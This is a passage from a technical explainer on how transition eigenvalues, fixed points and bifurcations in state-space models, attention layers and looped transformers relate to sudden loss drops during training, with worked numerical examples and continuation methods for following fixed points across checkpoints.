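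For example, let the first layer follow h₁′ = 0.9h₁ + 0.1 and the second h₂′ = 0.5h₂ + tanh(h₁′). The first state settles at 1 and the second at 1.52. The joint Jacobian at that point has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.38 in the starred position. Replacing tanh with a steeper function would change the 0.38 but leave the eigenvalues at 0.9 and 0.5.

With a constant token and every eigenvalue inside the unit circle, the first layer has one fixed point and approaches it from any starting state. The second layer's input therefore settles, so that layer also has one fixed point, and the same argument applies to each layer above it. If the functions between the layers are smooth, the stack's fixed point moves continuously as the weights change. Under these conditions, the fixed point of the teacher-forced stack cannot split, lose stability or disappear in a fold.

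A repeated phrase gives the same result if we treat one pass through the phrase as a single step. The short convolution in Mamba layers, which mixes the last few inputs, also leaves the conclusion unchanged, because its buffer of recent inputs empties after a few tokens and so only adds eigenvalues equal to zero.

### What breaks the argument

Only the teacher-forced map has zeros above the diagonal. The closed-loop map connects the top layer back to the bottom one, so it can bifurcate even when the teacher-forced map cannot. The derivation also does not cover layers with a nonlinear state update, such as the LSTM-style layers in some hybrid designs, because the diagonal block of such a layer changes with its state.

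Attention layers pose a different problem because they have no fixed-size state whose Jacobian has eigenvalues to track. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by rewriting attention as a linear recurrence. Softmax attention divides a weighted sum over earlier tokens by a normaliser η, the sum of the exponentiated attention scores. In the recurrence, each new token scales the whole state by a single factor, the previous η divided by the new one.

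This factor must be interpreted differently from a state-space eigenvalue. If every token receives the same score, the normaliser η grows by the same amount at each token, and the factor is 9/10 at the tenth token and 99/100 at the hundredth. It approaches 1 only because attention averages over more tokens, which happens even in an untrained model. The factor can also exceed 1 when the new normaliser is smaller than the old one. Rickenbach and colleagues rightly interpret this as giving more weight to earlier tokens, not as instability.

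DeltaNet, a linear recurrent layer whose transition matrix is not diagonal, violates the assumption that every eigenvalue is strictly below 1. Its matrix is I − βkkᵀ, where the layer computes the vector k and the number β from the token. If k has length 1, one eigenvalue is 1 − β and all the others are exactly 1. The layer overwrites what it has stored along the direction k and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has a continuous family of fixed points when the token is constant. The design produces this family throughout training, so finding it at a checkpoint is not evidence that training has just crossed a bifurcation.

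In some layers, the transition matrix does not change smoothly with the weights. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer whose transition matrix is the product of a diagonal matrix and a matrix of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each column. The layer puts each 1 in the row with the highest learned score. When a small change in the weights makes another row's score the highest, the 1 moves there at once, and the fixed point can jump even though every eigenvalue stays inside the unit circle.

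Finally, some models do not restrict their eigenvalues. *Dynamic Analysis and an Eigen Initializer for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a linear recurrent network trained to classify handwritten digits can end up with eigenvalues slightly above 1 in absolute value. Training sequences have a fixed length, so the network only has to keep its state from growing too large before the sequence ends. With an eigenvalue of 1.001, a displacement takes almost 700 steps to double. Eigenvalues in such a network can therefore cross the unit circle, and the loss may hardly change when they do.

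### How the designs keep their eigenvalues inside the circle

S4, an early state-space model, learns a system in continuous time and converts it into steps of length Δ. In its diagonal form, a learned number ã becomes the transition eigenvalue exp(Δã), whose absolute value depends only on Δ and the real part of ã. The real part commonly starts at −1/2, which gives an absolute value of 0.995 when Δ = 0.01.

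The layer is stable as long as the real part stays negative. A standard way to guarantee this is to store an unrestricted number w and use −eʷ as the real part. Training can then change w freely, but the eigenvalue reaches the unit circle only if w goes to minus infinity. Orvieto and colleagues' Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) uses exp(−ν + iθ) directly, where the positive number ν sets how fast the state decays and θ sets how far it rotates at each step.

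Mamba layers have real transition eigenvalues that depend on the token. *Extending SSMs with the Exponentially Weighted Signature* (2026) describes Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 in a common notation. Each entry of the state has a fixed decay rate r, and the layer computes a step size Δ from the token. The transition eigenvalue is exp(−rΔ), which is the α in the Mamba-2 update given earlier. Mamba-1 has a separate Δ and several decay rates for each channel, whereas Mamba-2 uses one r and one Δ for each head, which is a group of channels.

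| Design | Transition eigenvalue | Possible values | Needs a text to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4, diagonal form | exp(Δã), real part of ã equal to −eʷ | Complex, inside the unit circle | No |
| LRU | exp(−ν + iθ) with ν above 0 | Complex, inside the unit circle | No |
| Mamba-1 | exp(−rΔ), one Δ per channel | Between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Mamba-2 | exp(−rΔ), one r and one Δ per head | Between 0 and 1 | Yes |
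| DeltaNet | 1 and 1 − β | From 0 to 1 | Only for β |

For S4 and the LRU, the formula gives the transition eigenvalues from the saved weights alone. For Mamba, the weights supply r, but Δ comes from running the model on a text. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, plotted exp(−r) for all 48 layers of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters and found values close to 0 and close to 1 throughout. These would be the transition eigenvalues if every Δ were 1. When Δ is 0.01, a plotted value of 0.1 corresponds to an actual eigenvalue of 0.977. Tracking only r across checkpoints would also miss any change in the weights that compute Δ.

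Rounding can also move an eigenvalue onto the unit circle. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so it rounds an eigenvalue of 0.999 to exactly 1. An analysis should use the same precision for the recurrence as the training run did. Otherwise it may show eigenvalues on the unit circle that the model never had, or miss ones that rounding put there.

### Matching eigenvalues across checkpoints

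In a diagonal model, each eigenvalue has a fixed place in the weights. The fifth entry of a given channel in layer 12, for example, can be followed through a run's checkpoints without first matching eigenvalues between them. If the eigenvalues depend on the input, they also have to be compared on the same text, token by token.

The eigenvalues of a dense transition matrix come in no particular order, so following them from one checkpoint to the next requires matching two lists. The usual method is to choose the pairing that minimizes the total distance between matched eigenvalues. This works as long as the eigenvalues move less between checkpoints than the gaps between them.

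Tracking individual eigenvalues across checkpoints fails when they collide. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks to respond to noise with a damped oscillation. In some runs, one eigenvalue emerged along the negative real axis, followed by a second, and the two collided and left the axis as a complex pair. When the target had three time scales instead, two eigenvalues collided, separated and collided again before settling. The researchers published videos because they found these paths so hard to follow from snapshots.

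Eigenvalues also move unusually fast near a collision. A two-by-two matrix with 0.5 in both diagonal entries and off-diagonal entries whose product is p has eigenvalues 0.5 ± √p. As p falls from 0.0001 to −0.0001, the eigenvalues go from 0.5 ± 0.01 to 0.5 ± 0.01i. This tiny change in the weights turns steady decay into decay with a slight rotation. The fixed point stays stable throughout, so this is not a bifurcation in the sense that matters here, although it would look like a sudden event in a plot of the eigenvalues.

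The plot's scale can also hide changes. An increase in an eigenvalue from 0.99 to 0.999 is barely visible on an axis from 0 to 1, yet it makes the memory ten times longer. It is better to plot the number of steps after which 37% of a signal remains, which is −1/ln|a| for an eigenvalue a. This number is about 9.5 for 0.9, 99.5 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999.

### Why input-dependent models need products

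In a Mamba layer, the eigenvalue at one token determines only what happens at that token. Rickenbach and colleagues prove that the influence of an earlier input on a later output depends on the product of all the eigenvalues in between. Lu and colleagues use the fact that, for Mamba, this product equals exp(−rS), where S is the sum of the step sizes Δ over those tokens.

The average eigenvalue is a poor substitute for the product of the eigenvalues. Suppose r = 1, and Δ is 0.01 at 99 tokens and 5 at one token, where the layer almost clears its state. The average eigenvalue is 0.980, which would imply that 14% of a signal survives the hundred tokens. The product is 0.0025, so only 0.25% survives. Adding up the step sizes gives the correct result, because they sum to 5.99 and exp(−5.99) is 0.0025.

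Multiplying eigenvalues works for Mamba because its matrices are diagonal. Terzić and colleagues note that different transition matrices share a set of eigenvectors only if the order of multiplication makes no difference. Otherwise, their eigenvalues can be badly misleading about whether the state grows. For example, suppose one matrix puts twice the state's second entry in the first position, another puts twice the first entry in the second position, and both set everything else to zero. All their eigenvalues are zero, but alternating between them multiplies the state by 4 every two tokens. For dense matrices, we therefore have to multiply the matrices themselves. DeltaNet's matrices are not diagonal, but when β is between 0 and 1 and k has length 1, none of them can lengthen a vector, so their product cannot make the state explode.

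*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) uses the product to derive a general bound on the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic rate at which small differences between two states grow over an endless sequence. For one entry of a Mamba layer, the logarithm of the product after T tokens is −rS. Dividing by T gives −r times the average step size. Since r and the step sizes are never negative, the exponent is at most zero. For example, with r = 1 and an average step of 0.01, it is −0.01 per token.

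The proof depends only on how the layer computes its eigenvalues, so it holds at every checkpoint, including at random initialization and in the middle of a loss spike. A negative exponent in such a layer therefore doesn't indicate whether a jump was about to happen, though the size of the exponent does measure memory.

The bound also omits some ways a small change can grow. The exponent covers only the direct path from old state to new state within one layer, but a change in the input also alters Δ and B, and each layer passes its changes to the next. These effects can amplify a difference for a while before it fades, which is a reason to measure Jacobian spectra for whole blocks. Halloran and colleagues tested the effect of small changes in practice by running pretrained models in 16-bit arithmetic. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test shifted by an average of 0.10 or 0.48 points for Mamba,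 depending on the format, and by 0.13 or 0.41 points for comparable transformers. Despite the bound, Mamba was not clearly more robust than the transformers on this test.

### Sudden effects without a crossing

Suppose a one-number state has to carry a signal of size 1 for 100 steps with no other input, and the output is the state itself.

| Transition eigenvalue | Fraction retained after 100 steps | Squared error |
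|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The model goes from complete failure to near success, although the eigenvalue moves by less than 0.1 and never reaches 1. The layer has one stable fixed point throughout.

This can also produce a plateau in training. If the layer stores its eigenvalue as exp(−eʷ), each of the two moves in the table lowers w by about 2.3. But a small change in w alters the retained fraction about 1,300 times more at an eigenvalue of 0.99 than at 0.9. Plain gradient descent would therefore improve slowly for a long time, then quickly. Adam's rescaling would shorten the plateau. The drop does not require a bifurcation, though how abrupt it looks depends on the optimiser and the rest of the run.

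Real sequences also have other inputs in between, which take up some of the limited space in the state. In *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025) measure this with a memory function. For each delay, it gives the share of the variation in a random input that the best linear readout can recover from the current state. These shares cannot add up to more than the number of entries in the state, so a layer can remember inputs for longer only by remembering them less accurately.

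For a one-dimensional state with eigenvalue a, the memory function at delay τ is (1 − a²)a^(2τ). At a delay of 100, it is about 10⁻¹⁰ for a = 0.9, 0.0027 for 0.99 and 0.0016 for 0.999. Moving a closer to 1 eventually worsens recall at this delay because the state also retains more of the other inputs. A longer memory does not guarantee a lower loss, so if an eigenvalue moves towards 1 when the loss drops, researchers still need to show that the change helps with the task.

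Guan and colleagues show that the memory function also controls learning. For a linear readout and random inputs, the target affects the gradient only through delays at which the memory function is above zero. If the task depends on inputs that the state no longer retains, the gradient contains almost no information about them, and training stalls.

Their experiments on PathX fit this account. In this task, a model reads an image as a long sequence of pixels and decides whether a path connects two points. When the eigenvalues started as evenly spaced real numbers, which give a short memory, the best of six random seeds reached 82.0% accuracy and the worst 50.3%, about chance. Starting values designed for long memory gave between 90.3% and 92.2%. These final accuracies show that some runs never learned the task, but not whether the successful ones learned it suddenly.

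#### Learning to integrate

Bordelon and colleagues provide the clearest theory of a sharp loss drop in a linear network. Their networks had to keep a running sum of random noise that faded at a slow rate c*. When the initial weights were small, the loss stayed high while the input and output weights lined up. The time this took grew logarithmically as the initial weights were made smaller. A single eigenvalue then separated from the others and moved towards the value the task required.

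After the weights have lined up, the network's response to a single input is u²e^(−ct), where u² is its strength, c is its decay rate and t is time. The loss is

L = u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c*) + 1/(2c*).

With u = 1 and a target of c* = 0.01, this formula gives a loss of 48.5 at c = 1, 36.8 at c = 0.1, 8.3 at c = 0.02 and zero at c = 0.01. Reducing the decay rate c from 1 to 0.1 removes only about a quarter of the loss, and reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 removes the rest. The eigenvalues over one unit of time for these four decay rates are 0.37, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99.

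The movement of c also speeds up. Bordelon and colleagues solved the case in which u stays at 1 and c* approaches zero. The decay rate falls by 21% in the first half of the time it takes to reach zero, by 54% in the first nine tenths, and by the remaining 46% in the final tenth. They suggest this as a minimal model of long plateaus followed by rapid learning.

If c* is above zero, the drop ends before the network reaches the stability boundary at c = 0. The first term of the loss grows without limit near that boundary, so gradient descent with very small steps never reaches it. A large step could still cross the boundary if the design did not restrict the eigenvalue.

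In the same networks, the loss fell without the eigenvalues visibly moving when the initial weights were large enough for the range of initial eigenvalues to include the required one. The networks learned to combine time scales they already had. A loss drop can therefore involve the network's memory even if the eigenvalues stay still.

#### Negative eigenvalues and state tracking

An eigenvalue can also change what a layer can compute without approaching the unit circle. The simplest example is parity, which is whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. A layer can compute it with a one-number state h, updating the state to h′ = 1 − h when it reads a one and leaving it unchanged when it reads a zero. The state switches between 0 and 1 at each one, and the transition eigenvalue for a one is −1.

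Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that a linear recurrent model with finite precision cannot solve parity at every length if all its transition eigenvalues are real and non-negative. On a long run of ones, the state of such a model converges or diverges without alternating, so its output eventually stops changing while the correct answer keeps flipping. The theorem applies to standard Mamba layers. When they widened the eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], diagonal models went from chance to perfect accuracy on parity for sequences of up to 256 bits, after training on sequences of at most 40 bits. They also trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the wider range and reported no loss of stability.

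If an eigenvalue for the token "one" moved from 0.5 to −0.99 over a series of checkpoints, it would pass through zero, where each one erases the previous state, and remain inside the unit circle. The layer would have one stable fixed point before and after. But the state would end up approaching that point by alternating from side to side, and after 40 ones the alternation would still have 67% of its initial size. That is enough for a later layer to read off the answer, so accuracy on short sequences could rise suddenly. With an eigenvalue of −0.9, only 1.5% would remain.

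A sign change is therefore worth recording separately from a crossing of the unit circle. It cannot occur in a standard Mamba model, because the exponential keeps every eigenvalue positive. A complex eigenvalue that rotates the state by a third of a turn at each token can count modulo 3, and Terzić and colleagues point out that a single complex number is enough for such a cyclic counter.

### What happens to eigenvalues in practice

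In theory, learning long memories should push eigenvalues towards the stability boundary. Wang and Li (2024) proved this in *StableSSM* for targets whose dependence on the past fades more slowly than exponentially. As the model grows to fit such a target more closely, its recurrent weights approach the boundary, and the fit becomes more sensitive to small errors in those weights. Storing the decay rate as eʷ or log(1 + eʷ) prevents this growing sensitivity, because an ordinary change in w then changes the rate only slightly when the rate is close to zero. An eigenvalue moving towards 1 during training is therefore expected when a model successfully learns a long-range task, and is not a warning of a bifurcation.

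Rickenbach and colleagues compared eigenvalues before and after training in six kinds of model, on tasks from image classification to language modelling. The absolute values of S4's eigenvalues were mostly between 0.5 and 1 before training and tightly concentrated around 1 afterwards. The eigenvalues of the LRU, Mamba-2 and softmax attention also moved well away from their starting distributions. Those of linear attention largely kept their starting distribution. Models that did well on tasks with long-range dependencies tended to have many eigenvalues close to 1. On a recall task that rewards forgetting irrelevant tokens, the successful models had more eigenvalues close to 0.

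To see how the changes unfolded, they plotted the eigenvalues at the start, middle and end of training for two tasks. Training on the image task lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data), so the measurements were 25 epochs apart. That is too far apart to show whether the eigenvalues moved gradually or all at once, or whether they moved before or after any change in the loss. The published histograms also group the values into bins and, for the input-dependent models, average over many sequences. A study of loss jumps would need a separate record for each head.

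Guan and colleagues also compared only the start and end of training, and found a smaller effect. Training lengthened the memory somewhat, but models that started with a short memory still ended with a shorter one than the specially designed starting values gave before any training. The output weights, however, changed a great deal.

They then froze the eigenvalues and trained everything else. With starting values designed for long memory, the frozen models matched or beat the trainable ones on most of six long-sequence tasks. Freezing raised the best accuracy from 86.3% to 90.6% on a document-matching task and from 92.2% to 93.2% on PathX, but lowered it slightly on ListOps, from 59.4% to 58.5%. With the evenly spaced real eigenvalues, freezing hurt performance, and the best result on PathX dropped from 82.0% to 66.9%.

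Freezing the transition eigenvalues tests whether a loss jump depends on their movement. If the jump still occurs, their movement was not necessary for it. If it disappears, the eigenvalues mattered, but in a teacher-forced stack of stable linear layers they must have acted by changing the model's memory. Guan and colleagues froze the eigenvalues from the start of training, which also changes the path that training takes. Freezing them at a checkpoint shortly before a known jump would give a closer comparison. In a Mamba model, this would mean holding both r and the step sizes Δ fixed, because the weights that compute Δ could otherwise change the memory.

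Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the eigenvalues another way, by changing them in a trained model to address Mamba's failure on texts longer than those it was trained on. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the largest state norm (a measure of the state's overall size) across the layers rose from 131 on texts of about 1,000 tokens to 1,331 on texts of 8,000. Rescaling the decay rates without changing the other weights improved performance on long texts. The eigenvalues can therefore strongly affect the loss while remaining inside the unit circle.

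Lu and colleagues' measurements suggest milder growth than the "state explosion" they describe. Beyond 8,000 tokens, the largest norm fell slightly and then stayed between about 1,130 and 1,160, even at 64,000 tokens. A stable linear layer behaves this way when its eigenvalues are very close to 1. For an eigenvalue a, a steady input can build up to 1/(1 − a) times its own size, which is 1,000 for a = 0.999, over thousands of tokens. If training moved an eigenvalue from 0.99 to 0.999, this build-up could make the state up to ten times larger and disturb the layers above, so a loss spike is possible without a bifurcation.

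## Can fixed points be followed from checkpoint to checkpoint in a full model?

A teacher-forced stack of stable linear layers has exactly one fixed point for each constant token, and that point cannot bifurcate. When the model's outputs become its inputs, the same weights can produce several fixed points, cycles or chaos, which cannot be detected from the transition eigenvalues. To detect such changes, researchers have to find the fixed points and follow them as the weights change. The standard numerical method for this, continuation, requires a fixed-size state and a smoothly varying parameter, and a language model's checkpoints do not directly provide either.

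### Following one fixed point

Write the update as F(h, p), where h is the state and p is the parameter. Continuation then works as follows:

1. Solve F(h, p) = h at a starting value of p. Newton's method takes a guess h and adds (I − J)⁻¹(F(h, p) − h), where J is the state Jacobian at the guess. It repeats this until the residual, F(h, p) − h, is negligible.
2. Predict the fixed point at a slightly different p. The curve of fixed points, called a branch, has slope (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂p, so a short step along this slope gives a good guess.
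3. Correct the guess with Newton's method at the new p.
4. Compute the multipliers and compare them with those at the previous point.
5. Shorten the next step if the correction was difficult, lengthen it if it was easy, and go back to step 2.

For the tanh neuron with w = 1.5, the upper fixed point is 0.859 at input v = 0. When v decreases to −0.1, extrapolating along its slope gives 0.815, one Newton correction gives 0.8013, and further corrections settle at 0.8011.

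This version fails at a fold, where a stable and an unstable fixed point merge in a saddle-node bifurcation. In the example, the fold is at v = −0.2075, where h = 0.577 and the multiplier is 1. I − J is zero there, so the slope is infinite, and at any lower v there is no fixed point nearby.

Pseudo-arclength continuation gets past the fold by treating p as another unknown. The analyst sets the distance to move along the branch, measured in h and p together, and Newton's method solves for both. In the example, the input v rises again after the fold while h keeps falling, and at v = −0.20 the method reaches the unstable partner, h = 0.50. Finding the partner confirms that the stable point merged with it at the fold, and that the search did not simply lose the stable point.

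The multipliers can also be used to detect flips and Neimark–Sacker bifurcations. The three types of bifurcation that nevertheless share a multiplier of +1 have to be distinguished by how their branches meet. The same method works for cycles of k steps, because each point of the cycle is a fixed point of F applied k times.

Once a crossing at +1 is close, it can be solved for directly. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, does this by adding the equations (J − I)v = 0 and vᵀv = 1 to the fixed-point equation. These two equations have a solution v only where J has an eigenvalue of exactly +1, so a solution of the full system is the bifurcation point.

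### A path between two checkpoints

Training leaves behind separate sets of weights, not a smooth parameter. The simplest way to supply one is to interpolate between two checkpoints A and B:

θ(s) = (1 − s)θ_A + sθ_B.

Continuation can then follow a fixed point as s goes from 0 to 1, with the same input token throughout. But training took a different path from this straight line, so the line may contain bifurcations that training never passed through.

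Continuation along the straight line between two checkpoints can find bifurcations that did not occur in training. For example, the two-weight network h′ = b·tanh(ch) has a fixed point at zero with multiplier bc. The multiplier is 0.98 both at checkpoint A, where b = 0.7 and c = 1.4, and at checkpoint B, where b = 1.4 and c = 0.7. Training could have kept bc at 0.98 between them, in which case nothing would have bifurcated. But on the straight line from A to B, the multiplier rises to 1.10 at the midpoint, so continuation would find a pitchfork at s = 0.04 and its reversal at s = 0.96, where s is the fraction of the distance from A to B.

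More checkpoints reduce this risk. If one saved checkpoint lies midway along the curved path, the false pitchfork still appears on each half, but it disappears with three evenly spaced checkpoints. An event that stays in place as the checkpoints get closer together is more credible than one found on a single long line.

Interpolation can also miss real bifurcations. The three-neuron Hopfield network crossed its bifurcation surface and soon crossed back, so checkpoints saved just before the first crossing and just after the second might show no difference.

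If the state stays bounded and the two checkpoints have different numbers of fixed points at the same input, every continuous path between them must contain a bifurcation. The checkpoints themselves are the evidence that something changed, and interpolating between them can then help identify the bifurcation's probable type. Even a complete record of training would not show exactly when training crossed the bifurcation, because the optimiser moves in finite steps and may jump over it.

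### When a state-space model reads its own output

Consider a layer with one state and the linear update h′ = λh + bx, whose prediction of the next input is tanh(ch). In generation, the prediction takes the place of x, and the update becomes

h′ = λh + b·tanh(ch).

The multiplier at zero is λ + bc. With λ = 0.9 and b = 0.2, it reaches 1 at c = 0.5, and two new fixed points appear. They are at ±0.48 when c = 0.51 and at ±1.32 when c = 0.6. The transition eigenvalue λ stays at 0.9 throughout.

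This pitchfork depends on the symmetry between h and −h, which a full model with biases would not normally have. If 0.001 is added to the update, the original fixed point moves smoothly upwards as c increases, and its multiplier rises to about 0.995 and then falls. The other two fixed points appear separately, in a saddle-node bifurcation near h = −0.38 at c = 0.52. Following only the original point would miss this bifurcation. To find it, one can also search for fixed points at the later checkpoint and follow them backwards through training until they disappear.

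Hess, Götz and Durstewitz (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, make the same substitution for a general linear state-space model with a nonlinear output. The closed-loop update has the form of an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network, except that the feedback can only pass through the predicted variables. They note that such a model can therefore be chaotic or multistable (have several attractors) when it generates autoregressively, even though its recurrence was linear in training.

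Hess and colleagues trained several models on voltage recordings from rodent neurons, which switch irregularly between quiet and active states. When Mamba-2 generated long sequences from its own output, it collapsed to a fixed point, although its short-term forecasts were about as good as those of a nonlinear recurrent network. On a measure of the distance between generated and real long-run behaviour, Mamba-2 scored 50.3 and the nonlinear network 0.68. The researchers attribute the collapse to exposure bias, the mismatch between training on real inputs and generating from predicted ones. They did not trace it to a bifurcation during training.

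Unlike these forecasting models, language models feed back a discrete token. Suppose a state-space model with stable linear layers uses greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. While it repeats a phrase, its state approaches the only fixed point that the phrase allows. The loop continues if, at every position, that state makes the phrase's next token the most probable one. It ends when a change in the weights makes another token the most probable at some position. All the multipliers can be well inside the unit circle when this happens, so the gap between the top two output scores is the quantity to monitor. This criterion follows from the uniqueness of the fixed point in such a stack, but experiments have yet to confirm how useful it is across checkpoints.

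### Does the pretraining loss depend on the loop?

Pretraining never runs the closed loop, so the loop's fixed points do not appear in the loss or the gradient. Suppose the data have brought the state to h = 1 in the one-state example. As c rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the prediction moves from 0.454 to 0.470. The loss changes by a similarly small amount, although the closed loop goes from one fixed point to three.

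A closed-loop bifurcation can still coincide with a loss jump if the same change in the weights produces both. For example, a model that suddenly learned to continue repeated text would predict such text better and might also fall into repetition loops more easily. The new loops would be a by-product of that learning and would not explain the drop in loss.

The bifurcation could be a cause if training itself ran the loop. That happens in reinforcement learning on generated answers, and in scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces the real input with the model's own prediction. Hess and colleagues point out that scheduled sampling makes the training recurrence nonlinear, so state-space models lose the fast parallel training they are designed for. Ordinary pretraining doesn't run the loop, so a closed-loop bifurcation can't directly explain a jump in its loss.

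### Substitutes for a transformer's state

A transformer's cache keeps growing, so its update maps one space into a larger one and the equation F(h) = h has no meaning. As Farid points out, the context never returns to an earlier state, so a claim about attractors in generated text can only concern the most recent tokens. Defining a fixed point therefore requires replacing the full context with something else.

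In a sufficiently simple transformer, a few numbers can summarize all the previous tokens. *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) gives an example with two tokens and uniform attention, in which the next-token probabilities depend only on the fraction of each token so far. The output scores are divided by a temperature before they become probabilities. At high temperature, the fraction has one attracting fixed point. Below a critical temperature, that point becomes unstable and two other fixed points attract, as in a pitchfork bifurcation. The reduction works because uniform attention ignores the order of the tokens. Attention in trained language models depends on content and position, so the fraction alone would not determine the next-token probabilities.

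#### A fixed window

Another option is to keep only the last k tokens. With greedy decoding, the model then has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually enter a cycle at every checkpoint, whatever it has learned. These states are also discrete, so there is no Jacobian or multiplier to track.

#### Feeding back the expected embedding

A continuous state makes derivatives possible. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, used a fixed prompt followed by a single vector. The model computes its next-token probabilities, and the next vector is the average of all token embeddings (the input vectors that represent tokens), weighted by these probabilities. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, this gives a smooth map from one vector of 896 numbers to the next, computed with the complete transformer.

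Jones solved for the cycles of this map with Newton's method and followed them while varying the temperature and the strength of steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. One cycle, in which the most probable token alternates between "is" and "it", merges with an unstable partner and disappears at a steering strength of 0.0628, where the critical multiplier equals 1 to within about 3 parts in 10¹³. A three-step cycle goes through nine successive period doublings on the way to chaos. Jones also used arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds to prove that three of the stable cycles exist in the full model. There is therefore no basic obstacle to following cycles this way in a pretrained transformer.

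However, Jones varied the temperature and steering strength, not the weights. The map also differs from ordinary generation in ways that affect the results. When Qwen2.5-7B was given its last 8 or 16 averaged vectors instead of one, the share of tested temperatures that produced chaotic behaviour rose from a third to over four fifths. Replacing the exact average with an average over eight sampled tokens cut the typical time spent near a vanished cycle from 120 steps to 7.8.

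Applying this map to checkpoints could also reveal too many bifurcations. Scaling up all the output scores by a constant factor has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and Jones found that changing the temperature alone could move the loop between periodic and chaotic behaviour. A model that merely became more confident during training might therefore pass through many bifurcations unrelated to its loss jumps. Repeating the analysis at several temperatures would help separate the effects of greater confidence from those of other changes.

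#### Repetition loops as attractors

The loops in which a model repeats the same phrase during ordinary generation are approximate attractors. Farid models such a loop as a potential well that deepens with each repetition, because the repeated text becomes part of the context. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, the barrier to leaving the loop grew and then levelled off. These loops are temporary under random sampling, which can always choose a different token eventually. The temperature needed to escape falls as the generation gets longer, roughly as 1/ln N for N tokens.

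Loops are easy to count at each checkpoint, but repeating text does not prove that the state is periodic. Jones examined 182 chaotic settings of the averaged-embedding map under a different steering vector. In 65 of them, the most probable token repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps while the probabilities kept changing. Conversely, a loop can vanish from greedy text because two nearly tied tokens swapped ranks. Loop counts can therefore help choose which checkpoints to study more closely, but they cannot establish a bifurcation by themselves.

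### Looped transformers

Looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to a text before predicting its tokens, come much closer to a recurrent network. For a given text, the state has a fixed size and the update is the same on every pass. The loop also runs during training, so a bifurcation of the update map can change the pretraining loss directly.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes the states of looped language models as approaching fixed points with more passes. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) trains models to reach them. The exact gradient for this training contains (I − J)⁻¹, the factor that makes gradients explode in the theorem of Eisenmann and colleagues. The usual practice of keeping only a few terms of its series limits that growth.

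A contractive loop, in which every pass brings any two states closer together, has only one fixed point and cannot bifurcate. Constraining only the linear part of the update is not enough to make the loop contractive. Kim's networks keep a fixed fraction of their previous state, which gives the linear part a spectral radius (largest absolute eigenvalue) of 0.90. But the nonlinear block also depends on the state, and in several of these networks a multiplier of the full map reached 1 as the input varied. In the stack of state-space layers, by contrast, the linear recurrence determines all the multipliers.

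A model can have a fixed point without computing its answer there. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, trained small looped transformers to copy information over several passes. One model's fixed point was more stable after training than at the start, yet the model gave correct answers only within a few passes of the number used in training, and it had lost the answer by the time it settled. A bifurcation of that fixed point might therefore leave the loss unchanged, even if a change in the brief path towards it could affect the loss greatly.

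Convergence also slows near a bifurcation. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that as the spectral radius approaches 1, a model may need so many passes that it never reaches its fixed point during training. At random initialisation, a minority of Buehlmaier's networks had not settled after 20,000 passes. The number of passes in training therefore limits how much any change in long-run behaviour can affect the loss.

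### Missed points, slow points and cost

Newton's method finds only a fixed point near its starting guess, and running the model forwards finds only the attractor that its starting state leads to. Jones mapped one region of temperature and steering strength by running the model from several starting states and by following known attractors across the region. Two families of attractors coexisted at 9,675 of the 49,152 settings, and a run from a single starting state would have found at most one of them. Pseudo-arclength continuation can find some hidden attractors by following a branch around its folds. Jones used it to follow one branch from a stable six-step cycle through an unstable one to a second stable cycle. Finding a branch that isn't connected to the starting one still requires a separate search.

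Proving that a search has found every fixed point is harder. SCYFI can in principle try every pattern of active units in a piecewise-linear network, but a smooth transformer has no such patterns to try. Jones proved that the averaged-embedding loop has exactly one fixed point above a certain temperature. For the small model, the proof requires a temperature of at least 2,700, whereas chaos in the unsteered models ended below 2.

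A slow point is a state that barely moves but is not fixed, as in a ghost. At a steering strength 0.000003 above the point where the "is it" cycle disappears, Jones's formula gives a movement of only about 0.000015 every two steps in the slowest part of the passage. A search that accepted any movement below 0.0001 would report a cycle that no longer exists. Buehlmaier accepts a fixed point only if its residual is below 10⁻⁹ of the size of the state, strict enough to rule out this case. Newton's method should also converge at a true isolated fixed point and fail at a ghost.

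Many models train in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding prevents the search from reaching such a small residual, so the search needs higher precision. Running the model in its original precision from the fixed point would then show whether rounding moves the state away from that point.

Some networks have a continuous family of fixed points instead of isolated ones. Hazelden and Shea-Brown took a network trained on 15 tasks, held its weights fixed, and varied an input that distinguishes its response phase from its memory phase. In one task, a single stable fixed point gave way to a ring of nearly neutral ones, which stored the stimulus. Along such a ring, I − J is nearly singular, and repeated searches for a fixed point end at different points on the ring. An analyst who treated these as separate attractors would count bifurcations that had not occurred.

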